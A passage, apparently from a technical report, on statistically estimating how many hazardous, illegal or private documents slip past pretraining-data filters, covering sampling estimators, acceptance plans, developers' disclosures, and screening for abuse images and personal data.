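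The other 80 targets are spread among nearly 396 million lower-scoring documents, or about 1 in every 4.9 million. Finding even one with the same confidence would require checking about 15 million documents.

A developer also can't tell from the high-scoring sample whether there are 80 such targets or thousands. In an earlier variation on the example corpus, the filter missed 3,920 targets, 3,200 of them in languages missing from its training labels. If those 3,200 had very low scores and the other 720 were in the top group, the high-scoring sample would look the same as before, even though the filter missed almost five times as many targets. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 3,200, the developer would need to check about 370,000 low-scoring documents.

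It is therefore best to sample both groups, but more heavily where scores are high. The developer then has to correct for the unequal sampling. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, describes the standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which counts each sampled item as 1 divided by its chance of selection. If document $i$ had a chance $s_i$ of being in the sample, the estimated number of targets is

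$$\hat{T} = \sum_{\text{targets found}} \frac{1}{s_i}$$

Here is how this works for a sample with three targets:

| Part of the retained pile | Documents | Sampled | Each one counts as | Targets found | Estimated targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 0.1% | 396,000 | 1,650 | 240 | 3 | 720 |
| The rest | 395.6 million | 100,000 | 3,956 | 0 | 0 |

Without the weights, the developer would see three targets in 101,650 documents and estimate that the filter had missed about 11,700.

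The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single sample. If the labeller had found one target in the low-scoring group, the estimate would have risen from 720 to about 4,700. The zero in the second row isn't strong evidence, since by the rule of three that group could contain up to 11,900 targets.

Weighting also requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a developer who samples only high-scoring documents can't correct for the ones left out. Leipus simulated several sampling methods for online content moderation and found that targeted sampling can greatly reduce random error but can also bias the estimate when the classifier's error rates or thresholds don't suit the true prevalence.

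### When the labeller makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the labeller is always right. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and they often use a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction. It needs three numbers:

- $q$ is the share of the sample that the labeller calls targets.
- $Se$, the sensitivity, is the share of real targets that the labeller recognises.
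- $Sp$, the specificity, is the share of harmless documents that the labeller correctly calls harmless.

If $r$ is the true share of targets, the labeller's positives consist of recognised targets and false alarms:

$$q = r\,Se + (1-r)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the correction:

$$r = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This works well for the flagged documents in the example corpus, of which 0.97% are targets. A labeller with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would label about 1.02% of them as targets, and the formula would correct that to 0.97%.

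The formula fails in the retained pile because false alarms far outnumber real targets. With 99.9% specificity, the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, or about 1,500 in a sample of 1.5 million that contains only about three real targets. The number of false alarms could easily be 76 higher or lower by chance, so three targets are too few to detect. In nearly half of such samples, the formula would give a negative number of targets. Scaled up to the whole retained pile, the margin of error is about 21,000 missed targets either way.

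The developer also has to know the labeller's specificity almost exactly. If it were 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the labeller would raise 150 more false alarms, which would add about 42,000 to the formula's estimate of missed targets. That is more targets than the corpus originally contained.

*The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example with a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Every positive result is real if the test never gives a false positive, but only 4.9% are real if it wrongly flags one in 13,000 healthy people.

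The rule of three also applies to checking that a labeller is good enough. To show that its false alarm rate is below 1 in 500,000, the developer would have to run it on 1.5 million harmless documents without a single false alarm. The developer would also need to know that all 1.5 million were harmless, which is what the labeller was supposed to establish.

Labellers can also apply different rules. In a lawsuit involving the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the plaintiffs retrained their classifier using only Walgreens' decisions about which sample documents were relevant. This process found another 77,003 relevant documents by February 2025, according to Boehning and Toal. If a labeller defines the target too narrowly, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

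### Checking the alarms again

A second, more careful review can remove most of the false alarms. If the labeller flags about 1,500 documents, an expert who spends ten minutes on each needs 250 hours, which is 1% of the time needed to read the whole sample. The expert has to be very accurate too. A false alarm rate of 1% would leave 15 harmless documents alongside the three real targets, so a third person may need to check the documents that remain.

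The expert never sees the documents that the original labeller rejects, so this method assumes that the labeller rarely rejects a real target. If the labeller recognises only 80% of targets, the upper bound from a clean sample rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$. For 1.5 million documents, this raises the bound from 790 missed targets to about 990.

The 80% has to apply to the targets in the retained pile, which are likely to be harder to recognise than those in a test set. The risk is greatest when the model that labelled the filter's training data also checks the filter's results, since it may miss the same targets for the same reasons. Forrest suggests that human reviewers may also overlook relevant documents when they know that someone has already judged the whole batch irrelevant. Mixing in some flagged documents, without identifying them, would reduce this effect.

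### Planting known targets

Instead of searching for missed targets, a developer can add known ones to the corpus before screening and count how many the filter removes. If it removes 980 out of 1,000, recall is about 98%, give or take one percentage point. The filter caught about 39,200 real targets, so the number it missed is about

$$39{,}200 \times \frac{20}{980} = 800$$

Planting documents doesn't require anyone to read what the filter kept. It also tests the whole process, including steps that a separate classifier test could leave out, such as extracting text from web pages and splitting long documents. The developer has to keep a list of the planted documents and delete any that remain before training.

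The method assumes that the filter is as likely to catch a planted target as a real one. That is doubtful if the planted documents come from the same collection as the classifier's training data, a weakness many labelled test sets share. Planting forum posts, translations and badly scanned pages as well would make the test more realistic.

Planted documents are also useful for checking the labeller. If someone hides 200 known targets in the sample and the labeller recognises 160, its sensitivity on that kind of document is about 80%.

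### Comparing two filters

A developer can also estimate recall by running a second filter over the same corpus and checking what share of the target documents it finds were also caught by the original filter. Biologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

If filter A catches $n_A$ targets, filter B catches $n_B$, and both catch $m$ of the same ones, then

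$$\text{recall of A} \approx \frac{m}{n_B}, \qquad \text{total targets} \approx \frac{n_A n_B}{m}$$

Suppose A is the example filter, with 39,200 catches, and B catches 36,000. If their errors are independent, they have 35,280 catches in common. The formulas then correctly give 98% recall for A and a total of 40,000 targets.

A labeller can estimate A's recall by reading a sample of the documents that B flagged. If 1% of those documents are targets, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 targets, of which A would typically have missed two. This is far less work than reading 1.5 million retained documents, but with only two misses, A's recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99.8%.

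The larger risk, as when combining filters, is that both miss the same documents. If B catches only 80 of the 800 targets that A missed, instead of the 720 expected if their errors were independent, the overlap rises to 35,920. The formula then gives a recall of 99.8% for A and an estimate of 87 missed targets instead of the actual 800.

To reduce this risk, B should use different evidence from A. For example, it could flag pages that link to known targets, whatever words they contain. The extra search in the patent case was a little like this. It used people's names to find emails that the original keywords had missed. The estimate of A's recall will instead be too low if B mostly finds types of document that A is bad at recognising.

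## Deciding whether the screened corpus passes

Before anyone reads the sample, the developer needs to set a rule for deciding whether to train on the corpus, because an estimate of how many targets got through isn't enough to decide that. The rule specifies how many documents to check and how many targets to tolerate among them. Manufacturers have used such rules, called acceptance plans, for about a century.

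Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. An inspector who can't test every part in a batch tests a random sample and rejects the whole batch if too many of the sampled parts fail. Sampling is the only option when a test destroys the item, as it does with ammunition. The US military spread the method during the Second World War through printed tables, which later became the standard MIL-STD-105. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1995, but manufacturers still use a descendant, ISO 2859-1.

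The ISO tables are far too lenient for rare targets, so a developer has to calculate a stricter plan. The tables' strictest level is 1 defective item in 10,000. At that level, an inspector checks 1,250 items and accepts the batch if none are defective. In the example corpus, 1 document in 10,000 is a target before any screening, so the unscreened corpus would pass this test 88% of the time.

### What a plan specifies

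The simplest plan has two numbers. The sample size, $n$, is how many documents the labeller checks, and the acceptance number, $c$, is the largest number of targets the sample can contain if the corpus is to pass. Four choices determine them:

- The **acceptable quality level**, $p_a$, is a rate of targets so low that the corpus should nearly always pass.
- The **rejectable quality level**, $p_r$, is a rate so high that the corpus should nearly always fail.
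- The **producer's risk**, α, is the chance that a corpus at the acceptable level fails.
- The **consumer's risk**, β, is the chance that a corpus at the rejectable level passes.

The names of the two risks come from trade, where wrongly rejecting a batch hurts the factory and wrongly accepting one hurts the buyer. An AI developer is usually both producer and inspector, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient plan.

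If a share $p$ of the retained pile is targets, the chance that the corpus passes is the chance that the sample contains $c$ targets or fewer:

$$P_{\text{pass}}(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance of finding exactly $k$ targets. Plotting the sum against $p$ gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, which starts at 100% for a corpus with no targets and falls as the rate rises. Real curves fall gradually, so a corpus with a rate between the acceptable and rejectable levels may pass or fail by luck. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the limit and then drop straight to zero.

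The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the corpus. When it isn't, an exact calculation has to account for each document being checked at most once.

### Three plans for the example corpus

Suppose the developer decides that a corpus with 1 target in 500,000 documents should pass only 5% of the time. Many plans meet this condition. The table compares three of them and shows how often each would fail a corpus with a tenth as many targets.

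| Targets allowed, $c$ | Documents to check, $n$ | Expert time at one minute each | A corpus with 1 target in 5 million fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 25,000 hours | 26% of the time |
| 1 | 2.4 million | 40,000 hours | 8% |
| 3 | 3.9 million | 65,000 hours | 1% |

A plan that allows no targets needs the smallest sample, but it fails many clean corpora. Under the second plan, which allows one target, a sample from the cleaner corpus contains 0.47 targets on average. The chance of finding none is 62% and the chance of finding exactly one is 30%, so the corpus passes 92% of the time.

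More points on the three curves show what happens between these rates and above the limit:

| True rate of targets | Passes with $c=0$ | Passes with $c=1$ | Passes with $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 million | 47% | 67% | 87% |
| 1 in 1 million | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 250,000 | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

The example filter leaves 1 target in 495,000 documents, so its corpus would fail about 95% of the time under any of the three plans. To pass 95% of the time with $c=0$, the corpus could contain only about 14 missed targets, which would require a recall of 99.97%. A developer who can't build a filter that good should draw a larger sample and allow a few targets in it.

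A developer who has set both quality levels and both risks can find the smallest plan by trying $c=0$, then 1, then 2, and upward. For each value, the developer calculates the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk low enough and the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk low enough. The search ends when the first size is no larger than the second. With quality levels of 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500,000, and both risks at 5%, the smallest plan has $c=2$ and a sample of 3.15 million documents.

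The required sample grows quickly as the acceptable level gets closer to the limit. If the acceptable level were 1 in 1 million instead, which is half the limit, the plan would need 15.7 million documents and would allow 22 targets.

A consumer's risk of 5% is the chance that a corpus at the limit passes. If the filter usually fails, the share of passing corpora that are bad can be much higher, so even a good test gives weak reassurance. Suppose nine out of ten corpora that developers test are at the limit of 1 in 500,000 and the tenth is ten times cleaner. With $c=0$, 4.5% of all tested corpora are at the limit and pass, while 7.4% are cleaner and pass, so about 38% of the passing corpora are at the limit.

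### Stopping early

Splitting the sample in two can reduce the number of documents that need labelling. Suppose the labeller first checks 2.02 million documents. The corpus passes if none are targets and fails if more than three are. Otherwise, the labeller checks another 2.02 million, and the corpus passes if the two samples together contain no more than three targets. This plan gives almost the same protection as checking 3.9 million documents with $c=3$, but requires about 2.7 million checks on average when the corpus has 1 target in 5 million documents, and 2.8 million when it has 1 in 500,000.

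A sequential plan goes further and reconsiders the decision after every document. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the usual method during the war. It compares how well the two quality levels explain what the labeller has found so far. After $m$ documents with $d$ targets among them, the ratio is approximately

$$\left(\frac{p_r}{p_a}\right)^{d} e^{-m(p_r-p_a)}$$

With both risks at 5%, the corpus fails when the ratio reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. For levels of 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500,000, the corpus passes if the first 1.64 million documents contain no targets, and each target found adds 1.28 million to the number of documents required to pass. The corpus fails if the second target turns up within the first 920,000 documents, the third within the first 2.2 million, and so on.

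On average, this plan needs about 2.1 million documents for a corpus at the acceptable level and 1.2 million for one at the rejectable level. The fixed plan with the same risks needs 3.15 million. A particular run can need many more documents than the average.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) brought these methods to machine learning in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. To check whether human annotators had labelled a batch of training examples correctly, they compared acceptance plans with the more common practice of estimating the error rate to within a chosen margin. In their stricter setting, they compared a plan that should fail a batch with 1% errors at most 1% of the time, and pass one with 3% errors at most 10% of the time, with estimating the error rate to within one percentage point.

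They found that an acceptance plan could need up to 50% fewer checks. This was the best case, from a sequential plan that switches to a fixed decision if it reaches the size of an ordinary single sample. Their simulations on two public datasets show how much the saving varies:

| Dataset and setting | Single sample | Sequential, with a cap | Estimating the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, 6.4% wrong, strict | 585 | 92 | 803–1,389 |
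| Film reviews, 2.0% wrong, strict | 682 | 462 | 992–1,993 |
| Film reviews, 2.0% wrong, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260–501 |

The news dataset was so bad that the sequential plan rejected it after fewer than 100 sentences. The quality of the film reviews fell between the strict test's two levels, so that test took longer and its verdicts were inconclusive. In the relaxed setting, the single-sample plan needed more checks than the smaller of the two estimates.

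An acceptance plan needs fewer checks than an estimate, but it shows only whether the corpus passes, so a developer who has to report how many targets remain still needs the estimate. Even an acceptance plan needs a very large number of checks when the limit is 1 in 500,000. Klie and colleagues worked with batches of 1,000 examples and error rates of a few percent, for which a few hundred checks are enough.

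### Choosing the batches

A factory's batches usually come from one machine or one shift. A developer has to choose how to divide a corpus into batches, and can do so by source, language, crawl date or any other property that might affect how well the filter works.

Testing the corpus as a whole can hide a bad part. Suppose the filter leaves 79 targets in the corpus, or 1 in 5 million documents, and all of them are among 4 million Russian pages. The corpus would pass with $c=0$ about three times in four, even though 1 in 51,000 of the Russian pages is a target. If the developer tested those pages separately, a sample of about 150,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one target.

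Testing batches separately takes more labelling, because the required sample depends mainly on the limit and hardly at all on the size of the batch. Dividing the retained documents into ten equal batches, with the same limit for each, raises the total sample from 1.5 million documents to almost 15 million. Using very small batches saves little. A batch of 1 million documents at the limit contains two targets, and a labeller would have to check 776,000 of the documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

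Running more tests also makes it more likely that a clean batch will fail by chance. If all ten batches were ten times cleaner than the limit, all ten would pass only 5% of the time with $c=0$. With $c=3$, they would all pass 92% of the time, but the labeller would need to check about 39 million documents.

The developer can reduce the work by using the classifier's scores to split the retained documents into batches with different limits on missed targets. Suppose the developer can tolerate about 800 missed targets in total, and allows half of them among the highest-scoring 0.1% of retained documents and half among the rest. A sample of about 3,000 documents containing no targets is enough for the high-scoring batch to pass, while the other batch needs a sample of about 3 million. If most misses score just below the threshold, testing the high-scoring batch first will usually expose a bad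 filter, and the developer can postpone the larger test until the corpus passes the smaller one.

Within a batch, the labeller should check documents chosen individually at random rather than whole files. Large corpora are stored in files of many thousands of documents, and neighbouring documents may come from the same website, so the missed targets may be concentrated in a few files. In an extreme case, all 800 missed targets are in one file of 10,000 documents. A labeller who checked 150 random files would then read 1.5 million documents but have only a 0.4% chance of opening the file that contains them. Klie and colleagues give similar advice for annotation, recommending a sample of sentences rather than single labels when several labels in a sentence can go wrong together.

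### What to do after a failure

The developer shouldn't simply draw another sample. A corpus at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and so about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Deleting the targets the labeller found and then passing the corpus is just as bad, because in a sample of 1.5 million from the example corpus, each target found represents about 264 in the retained pile.

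The targets found are more useful for working out why the filter missed them. If they are all in one language or from one kind of website, the developer can drop that part of the corpus or train the filter on more examples like them. If they scored just below the threshold, lowering it may be enough.

Lowering the threshold may improve the odds of passing less than the developer expects. If it raised recall from 98% to 99%, the new corpus would still pass only 21% of the time with $c=0$, or 43% with $c=3$. Rescreening with a classifier that uses different evidence may catch more of the remaining targets and discard less of the harmless text. Either way, the next test needs a fresh sample, because the developer has already used the old one to fix the filter.

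Factories often respond to a failed batch by checking every item in it and replacing the bad ones. This puts a ceiling on the average rate of defects that leave the factory, called the average outgoing quality limit. If every batch arrives with a rate $p$, only the batches that pass contribute any defects, so the average rate afterwards is roughly

$$p \times P_{\text{pass}}(p)$$

The average defect rate after inspection is highest at intermediate values of $p$, because there are few defects to begin with when $p$ is low, and most batches fail and are cleaned by the factory when $p$ is high. With $c=0$, the worst case is at $p = 1/n$, where the average is $1/(en)$, with $e$ about 2.718. For a sample of 1.5 million, that is 1 in 4.1 million, much lower than the rejectable level of 1 in 500,000. This limit applies to the average over many batches, and any single batch that passes can be worse.

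This guarantee depends on removing every target from failed batches, and a developer has no perfect way to find targets. Suppose rescreening removes 80% of the targets in each failed batch. If incoming batches contain targets at a rate of 1 in 500,000, the average rate afterwards is about 1 in 2.1 million. But if they contain targets at a rate of 1 in 50,000, nearly all of them fail and the average is about 1 in 250,000, twice the limit. Dirtier batches now always lead to a dirtier corpus, with no ceiling, so the developer has to test rescreened batches again.

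Dropping failed batches makes the corpus cleaner only if some batches have a higher rate of targets than others. If every batch has the same rate, the ones that pass do so by chance, and dropping the rest makes the corpus smaller but no cleaner. Dividing the corpus by properties that affect how well the filter works makes the rates more likely to differ, which is another reason to do it.

### Mistakes by the labeller

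The curves above assume a labeller who is always right. If the labeller recognises only 80% of targets, then with $c=0$ a corpus at the limit passes 9% of the time instead of 5%.

False alarms have the opposite effect, and at these rates they can make a plan useless. A labeller who wrongly flagged 1 harmless document in a million would fail a clean corpus 78% of the time with $c=0$. Allowing three targets and checking 3.9 million documents would lower that to only 54%, because the larger sample produces more false alarms. The plan should therefore specify who confirms each alarm before it counts against the corpus.

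### Limiting the number of targets

A limit on the rate of missed targets allows more of them in a larger corpus. If the harm depends on the number of missed targets, the developer should set a limit on that number and calculate the allowed rate from it.

Let $M$ be the number of missed targets that should fail the test 95% of the time, and $N$ the number of documents in the retained pile. With $c=0$, the rule of three gives a sample size of roughly

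$$n \approx \frac{3N}{M}$$

For a given limit on targets, the labeller therefore has to check a fixed share of the pile, so larger corpora need larger samples. For a limit of 800 targets, the share is about 0.4%, or 15 million documents in a corpus ten times the size of the example. A limit of 250 in the example corpus would require checking 4.7 million documents. The approximation is inaccurate for very small limits. The exact calculation gives a sample of about a quarter of the example corpus for a limit of 10 targets.

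Nobody knows what the limit $M$ should be for weapons-related biology. Image-model researchers have the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, lists as an open question whether removing 99.9% of such images from the training data is enough to stop a model from learning to produce them. Developers can use an acceptance plan to test whether a corpus meets a limit, but they have to get the limit from experiments on trained models.

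### What developers publish

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason to release a model's weights. To assess such a claim, an outsider would need at least the filter's recall, the share of documents it removed, and the size and result of a random check of the remaining documents, but the largest developers publish almost none of this.

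OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters built for GPT-4o, an earlier model, but its description of the filtering includes no figures. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI also downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. If OpenAI did this by dropping half of the documents at random, knowledge that appears in many documents would hardly be affected. A fact in only three documents would have a one in eight chance of disappearing, and a fact in 40 would almost certainly survive.

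OpenAI's later documents are no more specific. OpenAI says its data processing for GPT-5.6 includes "rigorous filtering". In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment to changes that included the composition of the pretraining data, but does not quantify those changes there.

Chen and colleagues reported a threshold and an F1 of 0.94 for their chosen classifier, but didn't report recall separately. An F1 of 0.94 is compatible with any recall from 89% to 100%, so even if the synthetic test documents were representative, the classifier could miss anywhere from none to about 4,500 of the targets in the example corpus. Chen and colleagues also didn't report how many of the flagged documents they read.

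In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it cleans its data with several methods, "including deduplication and classification". The card's summary of protections against chemical and biological weapons lists access controls, security for the model's weights and classifiers that run while people use the model, but not pretraining filters. The missing figures therefore matter less for these models, whose safety case doesn't rest on filtering, than for OpenAI's open-weight models, which people can run without OpenAI's other safeguards.

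Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering harmful content "on a case-by-case basis", including pornographic and violent material and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse. The description gives no rates and doesn't list weapons-related biology.

Smaller projects and academic researchers tend to publish more. The table lists the figures that each one gives where it describes its filtering.

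| Project | Share flagged or removed | Recall | Check of the retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | 8.42% of web documents for the keyword list, 0.94% for the chain at a threshold of 0.5 | 98% for the list, on a test set | No random sample |
| *MONET*, unsafe images | 2.1% of images | Not stated | Images similar to known unsafe ones |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, harmful text | 4.7% of documents scored as harmful | Not stated | None, but 975 flagged documents checked |
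| *Beam Model Technical Report*, sexual content and personal data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to reporting what an outsider would need to decide whether the corpus passes. But without a check of a random sample of the retained documents, their figures can't set an upper limit on how many target documents remained.

*MONET* (2026) describes a public collection of captioned images. Its developers first excluded 1.29 million images that an earlier safety review had flagged, then removed every image that any of three classifiers flagged. To check the retained data, they took a small set of known unsafe images, found the 100 retained images most similar to each, and inspected them by eye. They found nothing harmful and concluded that this supported the filter's effectiveness.

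That search is a sensible way to look for near copies of known problems, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence than a find would have been. The three classifiers had probably already removed images that looked like typical unsafe ones, so any unsafe images that remained would tend to look different and fall outside the search. To check the corpus against a limit of 1 unsafe image in 500,000, the developers would have needed a random sample of about 1.5 million of their 118.6 million images with no unsafe ones in it.

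*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is unusual in giving a sample size. Its classifier scored documents from a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens for harmfulness, and an audit examined 975 documents that received the most severe score. Only 2.7% were actually severe, and 61% were harmless. The false positives included computer code, chemical safety data sheets and lookups of who owns a web address. Given the sample size, the true share of severe documents among those with the top score is probably between about 2% and 4%.

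The project kept harmful documents in training and annotated them, so low precision mattered less than it would for a developer who deleted what the classifier flagged. A second annotation lowered the scores of 85% of the documents that had scored 3, the lowest score that counted as harmful. The 4.7% that the classifier flagged as harmful is therefore probably a large overestimate. A developer who published only a flag rate could make its filter seem thorough when much of what it flagged was harmless.

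### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One part of the template requires a "general description" of the measures a developer took to avoid or remove illegal content, such as keywords and classifiers. It explicitly doesn't require details of internal practices or trade secrets, and it has no requirement to report rates. Most virology papers are legal, so a filter for dangerous biology doesn't clearly belong in this part, but developers can describe one under an optional heading.

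The answers are correspondingly brief. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists measures that "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" in a single sentence. Both companies left the optional heading empty.

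*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness. The reviewers object in particular to the word "may", which leaves readers unsure whether a developer took a measure for a given model. They think most developers are trying to satisfy the template's form without giving useful information. The template is partly at fault, though, because a developer could fill in the part on illegal content honestly and completely without saying how well its filter works.

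Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold the result of an acceptance test. A developer could report that a labeller who recognises 80% of targets checked 1.5 million random documents out of 396 million and found none, and that the corpus had failed two earlier tests. A competitor would learn very little from this about how to build the filter. Recall for each language and type of document is more sensitive, because it would show an attacker what kind of text gets through the filter. A developer could give those figures to an outside auditor, who could also draw the sample and so take the buyer's role in the test.

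## Screening for illegal, private or opted-out material

Developers have to remove some documents regardless of what a model would learn from them. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, privacy laws limit what anyone may do with personal information, and many website owners refuse to let AI developers use their pages. Developers can't train test models to decide how many of these documents to tolerate, because keeping even one can break the law or violate an owner's refusal.

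| | Abuse images | Personal data | Opted-out pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common | About 1 confirmed case per 6 million entries in one image dataset | Names in up to 1 in 10 captions in another | 4–8% of web text |
| What identifies a target | A match with a list of known files | Its format or context | The page's address and the site's rules for crawlers |
| Usual action | Delete the file | Replace the item | Delete the page |
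| Costlier error | A miss | Depends on the item | Usually a miss |

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, from Common Crawl's archives. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. That is 1 suspected image in 1.8 million entries and 1 confirmed image in 5.8 million. Confirmed images were therefore about 580 times rarer than the targets in the example corpus.

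To narrow the search, Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory took the links that LAION's own classifier had marked "not safe for work" and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images with lists of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images, checked the matches. The researchers also looked for images similar to the confirmed ones. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 more candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers did not view any abuse material themselves, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

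PhotoDNA checked only the images that LAION's classifier had scored as unsafe, so it couldn't find any illegal images scored as safe. The Stanford report calls its count "a significant undercount", both for this reason and because the lists were incomplete and many links no longer worked.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It compared the dataset with 16.2 million entries from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with a list from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It then removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. Nobody at LAION had to open a link, because it had calculated a fingerprint for each image in early 2023.

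LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only material that these organisations already knew about, though LAION says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. The Canadian, British and Stanford lists matched 1,129, 18 and 1,714 links. These add up to 2,861, so about 600 of the matches must be duplicates. This means that the Canadian list, with its 14 million images, matched only a little over a third of the links that Stanford's list had also matched. Some of Stanford's suspected images may have been harmless, but the small overlap still gives reason to doubt that the lists were complete.

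LAION's classifier scored most of the matched images above 0.99. LAION therefore also removed the 65 million entries (1.1% of the dataset) that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. Even if these included all 2,236 known links, the rule removed about 29,000 other entries for each one. It could also miss known material, because 92 of the images in Stanford's data scored below 0.95.

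The extra deletions hide the suspected links among tens of millions of others. If LAION had removed only the suspected links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions.

### Matching against known files

LAION matched images using cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's exact contents. Two different files almost never have the same code by accident, so a false alarm almost always means the list contains a mistake. However, resizing a picture changes its code.

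PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it can recognise resized copies. Different pictures sometimes get similar codes too, but the European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. If that rate applied to each image, screening all of LAION-5B would probably produce no false alarms.

That estimate has weak support. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace it to a 2019 report in which one of PhotoDNA's creators gives it without explaining how he calculated it. They found visibly different, unaltered pictures with very similar codes after processing between about 25,000 and 130,000 images, depending on how close they required the codes to be. They don't give a false positive rate for a web-scale training set, but their results are a good reason to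 have an authorised organisation confirm perceptual matches, as Stanford did.

Neither kind of hash can identify an abuse image that isn't on a list. A classifier might, but abuse images are so rare that even a classifier with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 5,800 harmless images for each abuse image. A developer could reasonably delete every flagged image, since losing 0.1% of a large image collection does little harm, while keeping an abuse image is a crime and seriously wrongs the victim.

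The usual ways of estimating recall don't work for abuse images. A random sample would need about 17 million images for a 95% chance of containing one abuse image at the confirmed rate, and most US institutions can't legally view the images to check. A developer can't plant real abuse images either, but it can add the codes of harmless test pictures to the list and see whether the system removes them. This tests whether the matching works, but doesn't measure how much abuse material is missing from the lists.

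### Finding personal data

Personal data is far more common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined 12.8 million captioned images from DataComp CommonPool, a dataset a thousand times as large. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal information, flagged names in 1.3 million of the captions (about 10%) and email addresses in 16,000 (about 1 in 800). Many of the flags were wrong when the researchers checked them by hand. But they found real passports, credit cards and birth certificates in the images, and they estimate that the full dataset has at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people with a public online presence.

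The simplest detectors match fixed patterns, such as the @ sign between a name and a domain in an email address, or the set length and format of a bank account number. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe using regular expressions to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers in the training data for a family of open Swiss models. They replaced each one with a marker that named the type of information. They left mathematical text and code alone because the patterns matched too many harmless strings there.

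Names and home addresses have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained detector that uses the surrounding words, for example to distinguish "Jordan" the person from Jordan the country. Presidio combines pattern matching with a model of this kind.

Replacing a private detail usually makes more sense than deleting the document that contains it. If a tenth of the documents in the example corpus contained someone's name, deleting them would remove 40 million documents and about 50 billion tokens. Replacing the names would change only a few words in each document, and a false alarm would alter one word instead of removing a whole page.

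Sometimes the whole document is private, though. *Olmo 3* points out that a research paper and a bank statement can contain the same name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Its filter used one language model to look for sensitive information on the first page of each PDF and another to identify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. It removed PDFs that contained personal information and were of a type not meant for publication. This removed 4.9% of the collection, or nearly 8 million documents. Because the models read only the beginning of each file, they can miss a private record later in a long one.

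### How accurate the detectors are

Detectors vary widely in how well they find even a well-defined target such as a US Social Security number. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four tools on 1,773 hand-labelled documents from an open collection of 400,000. Presidio found 97% of the documents with these numbers, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The study covered eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which none of the tools could detect. The tools also couldn't tell a home address from an office address. The researchers labelled the documents by hand instead, which a developer can't do for a pretraining corpus.

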